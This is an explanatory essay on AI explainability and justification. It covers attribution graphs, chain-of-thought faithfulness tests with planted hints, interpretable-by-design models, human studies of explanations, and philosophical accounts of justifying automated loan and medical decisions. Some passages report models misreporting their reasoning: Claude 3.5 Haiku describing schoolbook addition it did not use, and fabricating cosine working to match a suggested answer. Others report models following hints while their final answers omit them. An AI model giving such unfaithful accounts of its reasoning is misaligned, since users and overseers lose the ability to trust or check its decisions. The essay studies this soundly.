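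In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate a group that promotes naming a capital. Both then promote "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the model appears to use a two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

The error nodes guarantee the exact match, and only for that prompt, so the match is not evidence for this account. Lindsey and colleagues therefore changed the activity of features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give an answer that was not a capital. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated features for California, taken from a prompt about Oakland, the answer became "Sacramento".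 This is good evidence that the step through Texas affected the answer.

### How much the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the published cases are successes, and that even these show only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. For one example graph, Ameisen and colleagues report a *completeness* score of 0.80, which measures how much of the input to the important parts of the graph comes from features instead of error nodes. The graph's *replacement* score, the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt, is 0.61.

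Fixing the attention weights also leaves out why the model attends to some positions more than others. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model in what year the Second World War ended, with three lettered options. The graph for the correct answer, "B", showed that the model had picked up a signal marking B as correct, but not how it had identified 1945 as the right year. A bank that asked a model to choose between "(A) approve" and "(B) refuse" could likewise get an explanation that leaves out the reasons for the choice. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the graphs to explain attention weights through pairs of features, one at each of the two positions that the attention connects.

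Interventions have limits too. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that removing a single feature has no effect for most features, because others compensate. On average, only about 185 features had any effect in one small model and 255 in another. A feature can therefore contribute to an answer even if removing it changes nothing, as with either of the applicant's two phrases about her job. A graph small enough to read may also explain little. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that in one earlier study, circuits of about 100 features explained most of a model's behaviour on a grammar task, but the smaller circuits that the researchers interpreted had a faithfulness score of only 0.21.

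Some newer work tries to reduce the work the method requires. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that circuits built from the model's own neurons can be as sparse as those built from learned features, which would make the second network unnecessary. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling that researchers had done by hand. Automatic labels still need checking, because a plausible explanation is easy to produce. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that many methods, including feature attribution and some causal analyses, can give convincing explanations of networks with random parameters. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report its uncertainty.

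Another approach translates the model's internal state into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe the state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. The descriptions became more informative during training, and other methods supported several of the findings. But training rewards only the reconstruction, so a description could help to reconstruct the state without being true as a reader would understand it.

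### Asking the model

Most people who want to know why a language model gave an answer ask it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. Their attribution graph, an approximate map of the model's internal computation, instead showed two paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, the other used the final digits 6 and 9 to work out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95.

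The stated reasons are good, since anyone who follows them will see that 95 is correct, but they were not *operative*, meaning that they did not produce the answer. The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition through separate processes, and that its explanations imitate those in its training data. A reason can also be operative but bad. A model's explanation that it chose an option because a professor favoured it may be accurate, but it gives nobody grounds to accept the answer. Philosophers make a similar distinction between motivating and normative reasons.

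Whether a language model's explanation describes what produced its answer hardly matters for arithmetic, because anyone can check the sum. It matters more for a loan applicant. Suppose a bank's model refuses her and gives her debts as the reason, but would have approved her without a loan officer's note saying "I'd lean towards refusing". Her debts may be a good reason to refuse her, but if she looked for a mistake in the decision, she would check the debts and not the note.

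*Reasoning models* write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text can affect the answer, because it becomes part of the model's input, but it can also be a rationalisation. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but according to the graph it had divided the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the working changed to reach those. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the suggestions did not change the result.

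Some evidence suggests that models can report on their internal states. Brodsky's *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers inserted the internal pattern for a concept, such as "bread", while a model was doing something unrelated. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the change about one time in five. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) covers further attempts to map this ability. Identifying what caused an answer is much harder than reporting an inserted concept, which the Claude models usually failed to do.

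### Planting a hint

Researchers use planted hints to measure how often a chain of thought leaves out something that influenced the answer. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its chain of thought mentions using the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied this test to reasoning models.

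*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) uses two kinds of hint: a professor's suggestion, and a block of data before the question with a field that contains an answer. The reasoning must include an acknowledgement that the hint determined or changed the answer, and a mention of the hint is not enough. Earlier work had found that models acknowledge using a direct suggestion more often than using a hidden data field.

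Results also depend on which text the researchers read. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared the chain of thought with the final answer. The gap was largest for three models:

| Model | Chain of thought acknowledges the hint | Final answer acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

A developer who reads the chain of thought would nearly always learn about the hint, while a user who sees only the answer almost never would. An applicant, like the user, is likely to see only the answer.

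These percentages are less certain than they look because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. In the same study, a language model classified 69.7% of all the chains of thought as faithful, while a combination of keyword matching and another model classified 82.6% as faithful. For hints that encourage a model to agree with someone, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points.

Comparisons between models also depend on the choice of denominator. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports two rates. The first is the share of cue-following answers in which the reasoning records the decision to follow the cue. The second is the share of all cases with a cue in which the model follows it without recording this. Suppose one model follows 40 cues out of 100 and records 30 of those decisions, while another follows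 10 out of 100 and records 2. The first model is far more open by the first measure, at 75% against 20%, but slightly less open by the second, at 10% against 8%. The study also runs each question without a cue, to help exclude answers that the model would have given anyway. Its two judges agreed substantially, with agreement scores of about 0.75 and 0.77.

An acknowledgement doesn't prove faithfulness either. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes an attempt to make models more open by adjusting their internal states. If an adjusted model mentions a hint more often, the hint may have played no part in its answer, or the adjustment may have made the model use a hint it would otherwise have ignored.

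Planted hints are artificial, so a low score on them does not show that a model misreports its reasons for ordinary answers. A high score also does not show that the other reasons it gives affected its answers, since the test covers only the influence that the researchers planted. A bank can run a similar test on a real case by deleting the loan officer's note and asking the model again several times. If the refusals turn into approvals, the note affected the decision, regardless of the explanation the model gave.

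### Models that people can trace by design

Madsen and colleagues argue that all these methods are attempts to recover something that training never created. Their language model, Steerling-8B, has about eight billion parameters and computes each logit as a sum of contributions from named concepts, plus a remainder. To train it, they labelled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts. They also trained it to fill in hidden words, so it has learned to recognise a missing word, which gives Integrated Gradients a meaningful baseline.

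Forcing every prediction through named concepts usually lowers accuracy, because the list leaves out information that the task needs. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes hybrid designs that add an unlabelled channel for this information. Steerling-8B does this too. Suppose its logit for "refuse" is 4, with 1.5 from a "debt" concept, 1.0 from "unemployment", 1.2 from unlabelled concepts and 0.3 from the remainder. The contributions add up exactly to the logit, but only 2.5 of the 4 comes from concepts that a person can read. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts, including unlabelled ones, account for 87.6% of the size of the contributions on average.

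Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. This comparison can't isolate the effect of making the model interpretable, because the other models also differ in computation and data. In a better test, which compared models with and without the concept layer, they found that the layer made performance slightly worse, by an amount that did not grow with scale. But they estimate that models of Steerling's type would still have a prediction error of 1.94 with unlimited computation, and the 90% interval, from 0.14 to 2.47, is too wide to be confident about much larger models. The figures also come from the company that develops Steerling.

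The guarantee is also narrower than "traceable" suggests. The sum shows how much the "unemployment" concept added to the refusal, but not how the network, still an ordinary transformer, detected that concept in the letter. A concept can also contain more than its label says. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. If the bank's "unemployment" concept also encoded information about the applicant's sex, for instance from mentions of maternity leave, its score would still correctly predict the effect of switching the concept off, but the applicant would see only the label "unemployment".

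## What people ask of explanations and do with them

An explanation can be accurate and still be useless to the person receiving it. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although experts on a model are badly placed to judge what will help anyone else. He surveyed more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out how people explain things to one another.

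He found that people's explanations are *contrastive*, meaning that they account for why one thing happened instead of another. They are *selective*, because people pick one or two causes out of very many, and their biases affect the choice. They are also *social*, because a speaker fits the explanation to what the listener seems to believe already. People seldom find a statistic satisfying by itself. If the bank tells an applicant that 60% of borrowers like her defaulted, she will want to know why they did.

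A list of 14 Shapley values does badly by these standards. It usually compares the applicant with an average person instead of someone who was approved, it covers every input, and it doesn't change to suit the reader. But Miller's findings describe what people expect, and an explanation can meet those expectations without being accurate. A bank that selects two causes to suit the applicant could leave out a cause she would have objected to.

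### Different jobs, different questions

A developer wants to know where the model will fail. Weld and Bansal point out in *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence* that even perfect accuracy on test data may not reassure her, because repeated testing may have fitted the model to those data, or future applicants may differ from past ones.

A professional who uses a model's output, such as a doctor or a loan officer, has to decide when to trust it over her own judgement. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings. A heat map of the important pixels would not have shown them how much weight to give the predictions. An auditor has to compare many decisions, so she needs access to the model and its data more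 than an explanation of any one case.

*Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) examined what people with little knowledge of AI want to know about AI systems by letting them ask the questions. The 24 participants included job-seekers, employment counsellors, retirees and care workers. Each had to vote on whether to adopt one of two systems: an Austrian algorithm for predicting job-seekers' chances of employment, which the employment agency never put into use, or a wristband that detects falls. Before voting, participants had half an hour to question a researcher, and for the second half of that time they also had a list of questions collected from AI developers and designers.

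They asked 31 questions about which inputs the system used and why. Most of these came before they saw the list, and almost all were about the employment algorithm. An attribution would answer some of them, but it would not help with the 18 questions about why anyone wanted the system or the 14 about how it would affect relations between people, such as job-seekers and their counsellors. One counsellor asked what options there were for correction, another asked whether the system would cover every population group, and a job-seeker asked about a right of appeal. People who thought a system was risky tended to ask about the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked.

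Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, found that decision subjects also want other people to work with them to make sense of a decision and to support them in contesting it, and that they want to know who is responsible for it.

### Predicting the model and noticing its mistakes

Weld and Bansal suggest judging whether a person understands a model by whether they can predict how a change in an input will change the output. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors tested a related ability in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), which reports experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two inputs or eight. Some saw the model's coefficients, while others saw only its predictions.

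Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. But seeing the coefficients did not make people follow the model more when doing so would have helped, and it made them worse at noticing the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suspected information overload. The coefficients were the model itself, so an inaccurate explanation can't account for this result.

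Post-hoc scores have a mixed record too. Schmude and colleagues cite a study of a financial robo-adviser in which SHAP explanations neither improved users' understanding nor helped them trust the system to the right degree. In another study they cite, interactive explanations improved people's comprehension of a student admissions model, but a later study using car insurance found the opposite.

The best-known positive result comes from the researchers who introduced LIME. They deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Stumpf reproduces these figures in the lecture *Explainable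 AI*.

The test was fairly easy because snow is simple to see and name, the students knew about misleading correlations, and the questions prompted them to look for a fault. Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations are much less reliable when nobody knows what the fault might be.

### Debugging and discovery

Attributions have also exposed faults that nobody planted. Sebastian Lapuschkin and co-authors used layer-wise relevance propagation to examine an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. For pictures of horses, the heat maps highlighted a corner of the image. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag there naming their source, and the classifier had learned to rely on it. Removing the tag from a picture stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a car made it label the picture "horse". Test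 accuracy had not revealed the problem because the test photographs had the tags too.

The heat map only raised a suspicion, but in a cooperative setting like this one the researchers could confirm it by editing the pictures.

Explanations may help most when people can act on them immediately. In an experiment that Stumpf describes, 77 people had 30 minutes to train a system to sort messages about hockey and baseball. Forty used a version called EluciDebug, which explained its predictions and let them correct its reasoning, and the other 37 could only label messages. EluciDebug reached 85% accuracy, against 77% for the other version, and its users adjusted 47 messages while the others labelled 182. EluciDebug users also scored higher on a test of how well they understood the system, at 15.8 against 10.4. But they had both explanations and better tools for making corrections, so the experiment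 can't show how much the explanations contributed. The classifier was also simple enough to explain exactly.

The discovery that a model predicted a low risk of death for asthmatic patients is a famous debugging success, but it is not evidence for post-hoc attributions. According to Weld and Bansal, researchers noticed the pattern because the model was transparent, with a separate graph for the effect of each input. A doctor who saw the graph for asthma could correct the model by setting that effect to zero.

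In science, an attribution can be useful even if it is only a hint. Alex Davies and co-authors at DeepMind (2021) trained a network to predict the signature, a property of knots, from geometric measurements. The network's gradients suggested that three of the measurements mattered most. Mathematicians on the team used these to form a conjecture, found that it was false, and proved a corrected version. The proof doesn't depend on the attribution, so an unreliable score could at worst have wasted their time.

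### Deciding with and without an explanation

Doctors and loan officers want explanations to help them make better decisions, which is a harder test for explanations to pass. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and co-authors asked people to judge whether reviews were positive and to answer questions from a law-school entrance exam. Participants received recommendations, with confidence levels, from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Some also received explanations produced by software or human experts. People with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but the explanations did not increase this gain. The explanations made participants more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

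Human-AI teams seldom outperform both the person and the AI working alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and co-authors found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread of people's scores), but fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that, in these experiments, the combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

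Suppose a loan officer judges 70% of applications correctly, a model judges 90% correctly, and the officer using the model judges 82% correctly. The model has improved the officer's accuracy by 12 points, but the bank would have done 8 points better by using the model alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. The pattern seems to hold for newer systems, although the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves.

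The 2026 analysis found larger gains over people alone when the AI provided explanations, whereas the 2024 study did not find that explanations made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues call the new finding exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the result has little bearing on attributions for a credit score. Nor does a larger gain over people alone mean that anyone got better at catching mistakes. An officer who copied the model in the example above would rise from 70% to 90%, so an explanation could produce a gain just by making her more compliant.

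To be more accurate than the AI, people have to catch its mistakes. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) counted how many participants were more accurate than the AI. Of the 80 who saw only a prediction, 24 were. The share was similar among people who also read a neutral explanation written by a language model, and lower among those whose explanation was meant to persuade. This analysis was also exploratory, but it agrees with the result from Bansal and co-authors.

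An explanation may help more if it addresses the mistake a person is likely to make. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations of why the AI's choice was better than the one the user would probably have made, and reported that these can improve people's own skill at the task. This seems a better aim than agreement with the AI for professionals who will sometimes have to work without it.

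### Feeling informed

People's ratings of their own understanding are a poor measure of what they know. After Schmude and colleagues had answered their questions for half an hour, nine participants were more confident in their vote, but only four said they understood the system better and six said they understood it less well. A lower rating can be a sign of learning. One job-seeker said the conversation had made her realise that she didn't understand the system. A retired participant based her high rating on television programmes she had watched about AI.

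An explanation can reassure people even if it contains no information. Malin Eiband and co-authors (2019) gave 30 people dietary recommendations with a real explanation, an empty one or none. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that bar charts made people's parole decisions fairer in an experiment where an AI system advised them. The charts supposedly showed how much each input contributed to the system's bias, but the researchers had no access to the model behind the COMPAS risk scores, so they used random numbers. The improvement therefore can't have come from learning the truth about the model. Perhaps the charts simply reminded people to think about fairness, in which case a written reminder might work as well.

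Preferences also vary with the person's role. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who assessed loan applications reported understanding counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), people rated the most complete explanations highest overall but preferred counterfactual and contrastive ones in the loan scenario. This may be because the second study worded its counterfactuals for the applicant, who can use advice about getting a loan, whereas an assessor needs to judge whether the application is sound.

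### Seeming fair

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared attributions and counterfactuals directly. They wrote fictional cases in which an automated system made a decision, such as refusing a loan or a promotion, and asked participants how fair the process was and whether the person affected deserved the outcome. The explanation listed each input's influence, stated what would have changed the decision, described a similar past case, or gave statistics for people of the same age, sex or occupation.

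In one experiment, 325 people each saw one style of explanation or none, and differences between the cases obscured any effect of the explanations. Style mattered mainly in a second experiment, where 65 people saw four lenders or insurers refuse the same person, each with a different style of explanation. Real applicants are usually like the people in the first experiment, since a bank gives them only one explanation.

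Binns and colleagues interviewed 19 more people and learned the reasons for such ratings. One participant approved of a refusal because the explanation included how much more income would have been enough. Another accepted that existing debts were relevant but thought the "minus 7" they received was out of proportion. Others objected to any judgement based on what similar people had done, and a better account of the statistics would not have answered that objection.

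In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023) used a loan scenario to separate the effect of explaining a decision from the effect of letting people contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the process seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

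A process can seem fair when it isn't. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) tested whether explanations help people notice a biased model. The explanations changed people's views of the model's fairness when it used a protected characteristic directly, but had no significant effect on those views when the bias came through a proxy. Whether or not they noticed the bias, people who saw explanations accepted more of it and made less fair decisions as a result. An auditor who relied on such explanations could also mistake a biased model for a fair one.

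### Contesting a decision

To contest a decision, a person has to find an error and persuade someone to correct it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analyses public submissions on the subject, notes that an explanation that helps someone decide whether to object may not be enough for the review that follows. It adds that counterfactual explanations are unlikely to provide enough information for a court case, and that a provider could in theory word an explanation to discourage objections.

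In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang (2026) examines which kinds of errors a counterfactual can help people detect, and proposes letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. A loan applicant who suspects that her postcode counted against her could then enter a different one and see whether the decision changes. If the bank instead chose a single counterfactual for her, she might learn only that a higher income would have been enough for approval.

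*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that LIME, anchors and counterfactuals are of limited value for contesting a decision. In its example, a bank refuses a woman credit because many people in her neighbourhood have defaulted. An attribution might show her that the neighbourhood counted, and a counterfactual might show that she would have got the loan with a different address. To have the refusal reversed, she still has to convince the bank that her neighbours' defaults are a bad reason to refuse her.

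## Reasons that justify a decision

To defend a refusal, a bank has to give a good reason for it, and the reason that led to the refusal may not be a good one. In philosophy, a *motivating reason* is a consideration that led someone to act, and a *normative reason* is one that counts in favour of the act. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu illustrate the difference with John, who suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. This explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor for a test without putting patients at risk.

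The reason that motivates a decision is sometimes also a normative reason, one that counts in favour of the decision. For example, a loan officer may refuse an applicant because he believes she can't afford the repayments. If he is right, her inability to repay also counts in favour of refusing. A *justification* is an argument from normative reasons that a decision was right, or at least permissible.

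### Justification instead of explanation

Babic and colleagues think that organisations should justify automated decisions instead of trying to explain them with attributions. Their argument has four premises:

1. An effective explanation of a decision gives the motivating reasons for it.
2. Methods such as LIME and SHAP promise these reasons but don't deliver them, because they fit a simpler account to the model's output afterwards.
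3. These methods don't reliably supply normative reasons either, because a search for a good approximation takes no account of moral considerations.
4. People who ask whether a decision about them was acceptable need normative reasons.

They conclude that decision subjects have a claim to a justification rather than an explanation, and that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

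Their main example is Tom, who needs a kidney and asks why an algorithm has placed him low in the queue. A list of SHAP scores contains none of the information the hospital would need to answer him. The hospital would have to say how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good health it would give him compared with other patients. It might also have to show that it respected certain limits, such as never counting a patient's race.

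In an extreme version, the queue has 50 black patients, aged 20 to 30 and in good health, and 50 white patients, aged 50 to 60 and in poor health. The algorithm gives the first 50 places to the white patients, and Tom, who is black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify his place, and they reach this view without knowing anything about how the algorithm works.

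The second premise is partly right, but for a simpler reason than the one the paper gives. A model has no motives, so even a perfectly accurate attribution could only show which inputs affected the output. The motives belong to the people who chose the data, the prediction target and the cut-off. Tom would still learn something true about the algorithm from an accurate attribution, so the paper's claim that such methods are doomed to fail is too strong. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that claim, because even if Tom learned for certain that his age and weight had put him 57th, he would still have to ask whether these were good grounds for making him wait.

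Babic and colleagues also compare a justification with an appeal in court. In many American appeals, the judges accept the trial court's findings of fact and ask whether it made legal errors and whether its stated reasons are sound. They don't investigate what actually led the trial judge to her decision. She may be a former prosecutor who tends to believe the police, but her ruling stands if the reasons in her written opinion support it.

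The comparison between a court ruling and a credit decision is weaker than it looks, because a trial judge writes her own opinion and has to defend it in public. A credit model produces no written reasons, so the bank has to compose them afterwards and can choose whichever sound best. The paper acknowledges that an appeal reviews an existing justification, whereas the applicant is asking for a first one. It also concedes in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter. Motives therefore do sometimes count, since an appeal court would not uphold a verdict obtained by bribery merely because the opinion was well argued.

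### When nobody knows what produced the decision

Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant because he dislikes her accent, although her file shows that she could not afford the repayments. The bank has a good reason not to lend to her, and a fair officer would have refused her too. But this officer will probably also refuse an applicant with the same accent and an excellent file. A good reason found afterwards can settle whether the first applicant should get the loan, but not whether the bank should let the officer decide the next case.

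In *AI and the Value of Explanations*, Robinson (2022) recalls John Stuart Mill's example of a man who saves someone from drowning because he hopes for a reward. The rescue is still right, though he deserves less praise for it. Nobody needs to praise a credit model, so this reason for caring about motives matters little here. The bank needs to know whether the model will also be right about other people.

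Babic and colleagues would judge whether a decision rule is justified by looking at the pattern of outcomes. In one of their examples, a hospital treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, then notices that it refuses black patients four times as often as white patients. If the white patients really are sicker, the rule may still be defensible. If the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in black patients, the justification may fail. To tell which is true, the hospital needs a kind of explanation of how its measure behaves, but it would get this from medical examinations rather than attributions.

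The kidney queue raises the same difficulty. Babic and colleagues suggest that someone could try to defend Tom's place by saying that the order came from a lottery, though they think a lottery would usually be the wrong way to allocate organs. This defence works only if there was a lottery. A fair lottery would put all 50 white patients ahead of all 50 black patients about once in 10²⁹ draws, so nobody should accept the defence without proof that the lottery took place. Justifying a decision by appeal to a fair procedure requires someone to know that the decision came from that procedure.

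Zerilli therefore connects explanation and justification more closely, arguing that nobody can call an action justified without knowing why it happened. The reasons given must be the ones that led to the action. The test is whether someone who knows these reasons could predict the same decision if the events happened again, and predict new decisions much better than chance.

Such an explanation can be short. If a council bans tall buildings, residents can assess the ban once they know that the council wanted to protect an area's recreational facilities and believed the ban was necessary. Scans of the councillors' brains would not help them. Zerilli argues that a model in a human role should generally meet the same standard, where its "beliefs" are whatever generalisations its behaviour reflects. Once an explanation shows that the classifier relied on snow to distinguish wolves from huskies,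 anyone who knows that wolves also appear without snow can see that this is a bad reason.

That division of labour seems right, but attributions often fail Zerilli's own test. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that people who see SHAP scores may do no better than guessing when they predict how the model will respond to a changed input. Zerilli also notes that we can safely assume the good faith of supervised models because they have no hidden motives, but the bank that provides the explanation may have many. Some accurate explanations also leave an expert with nothing to judge, because the model relies on a correlation that nobody understands.

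### A moral right to explanation

Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, defends a right that would exist even if no statute granted it. She thinks people have such a right if it protects an important and widespread interest against a real threat, nothing else protects that interest equally well, and the burden is tolerable.

She calls this interest *informed self-advocacy*. People need to be able to influence the rules that institutions apply to them, plan their lives around those rules, and get mistakes corrected. This matters most where an institution has power over people who can't reasonably avoid it. Her opening example is Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*. The authorities arrest him and eventually execute him without ever telling him the charge. He couldn't have obeyed the rule because he didn't know it, and he can't appeal the verdict without understanding it.

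Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need more than evidence that something went wrong. Behm applied in 2012 and 2013 for several low-skilled jobs for which he was qualified. Every employer used a personality test and turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family and would not have known how to act on a "red" score. Similarly, an applicant who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score can't challenge this effectively until she knows that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, and that the score may be a poor sign of it.

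Vredenburgh concludes that institutions owe people the rule, along with the main reasons for having it and for applying it in this case. They also owe people a causal account of what they generally have to do to satisfy the rule. She doesn't usually require institutions to give the motivating reasons behind an individual decision. For instance, when the Australian government used an algorithm to detect overpaid benefits, it assumed that people earned their annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including when they had no income and were entitled to benefits. Once people knew the method, they could show that their bills were wrong without a separate explanation of each bill.

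Vredenburgh's right to explanation is therefore close to the right to justification that Babic and colleagues propose. The main difference is that she requires the explanation to be true. A bank that refused someone under one rule could not meet this requirement by giving excellent reasons for a different rule.

The cost of explanations is harder to defend. A rule simple enough to understand may describe a complex model badly, while a detailed account for each applicant would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes general descriptions of the rules and free help from experts in using them, like the help caseworkers give in welfare offices. When the stakes are high and an institution distributes harms or entitlements, she would rule out opaque procedures that prevent people from learning how to meet the rules. She also relies on explainability software to keep costs down. This is the weakest part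 of her case, because a simplified rule can misdescribe an individual refusal, as the surrogate for the first bank's model did.

*No right to an explanation* argues that there is no right to an explanation for most decisions and most kinds of explanation. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead, because the explanations people want are difficult or impossible to extract. But someone a bank has wrongly refused still needs a way to get her case corrected, even if the bank's overall results are good.

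Babic and colleagues think the duty to give a justification depends on the decision. Nobody needs a justification for each trade by an automated trading system, but a patient who is denied scarce medical care may have a right to one. For decisions in between, people could receive one on request. Having to justify a decision can check the decision-maker's power, make an institution reconsider its rule, and show respect for the person who loses out. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarises an argument by the philosopher Seth Lazar that the public must also be able to know about governing power and challenge it, which opaque systems may make impossible.

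### What a justification contains

To justify refusing an applicant, a bank needs a legitimate aim, a defensible rule, and evidence that the rule serves the aim. It must also have the correct facts about the applicant, apply the rule to them correctly, and give her a way to object. These requirements apply to the earlier case of the woman with a high income whom the first bank refused because of a past bankruptcy.

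Suppose the bank's aim is to avoid loans that lose money on average, and that it earns $1,000 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $5,000 on each default. It breaks even when one borrower in six defaults, or about 17%. Before it adopted the rule against bankruptcies, it lent to 100 people who had one:

| Past borrowers with a bankruptcy | Number | Defaults | Default rate | Result for the bank |
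|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 70 | 7 | 10% | $28,000 profit |
| Low income | 30 | 15 | 50% | $60,000 loss |
| Total | 100 | 22 | 22% | $32,000 loss |

The loss comes entirely from people with low incomes, although the total seems to support the rule because 22% is above the break-even rate. Lending to people like her makes the bank money, so refusing her works against its own aim. Under the rule, the bank no longer lends to anyone with a bankruptcy, so it will never discover the mistake from new records.

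An attribution would be the same whatever these figures were, so it can support only some parts of a justification, and only in a limited way:

| Part of the justification | What the bank has to show her | What an attribution can add |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | It wants to avoid loans that lose money | Nothing |
| Defensible rule | It may fairly count a bankruptcy against people | It may reveal an unacceptable input, but can't show that an input is acceptable |
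| Evidence that the rule serves the aim | People like her default too often | Nothing |
| Correct facts | The bankruptcy on file is really hers | It can show which entries to check first |
| Correct application | The model and the cut-off treated her as the rule says | It can offer some evidence about the model, if the scores are reliable, but leaves out the cut-off |
| A way to object | Someone will consider her reply and can reverse the decision | It may suggest grounds for an objection |

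The bank could publish the first three parts once for all applicants. Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò proposed something like this in 2021 under the name *design publicity*. The organisation states the goal the system was designed to achieve, explains how it measures success, and gives evidence of how far the system achieves the goal. They argue that if the goal and the degree of success are justifiable, and the organisation uses the system consistently, every resulting decision is justified, including those that rest on wrong predictions. They draw on John Rawls's idea of procedural justice, in which a fair procedure makes its results fair.

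This answers an unrealistic demand, since no lender can avoid refusing some people who would have repaid. But it depends heavily on how finely the organisation measures success. The bank could publish the 22% figure, apply its rule to everyone, and claim that all its refusals were justified, even though it had no good reason to refuse people with high incomes. Design publicity also doesn't tell an applicant whether her own file is correct.

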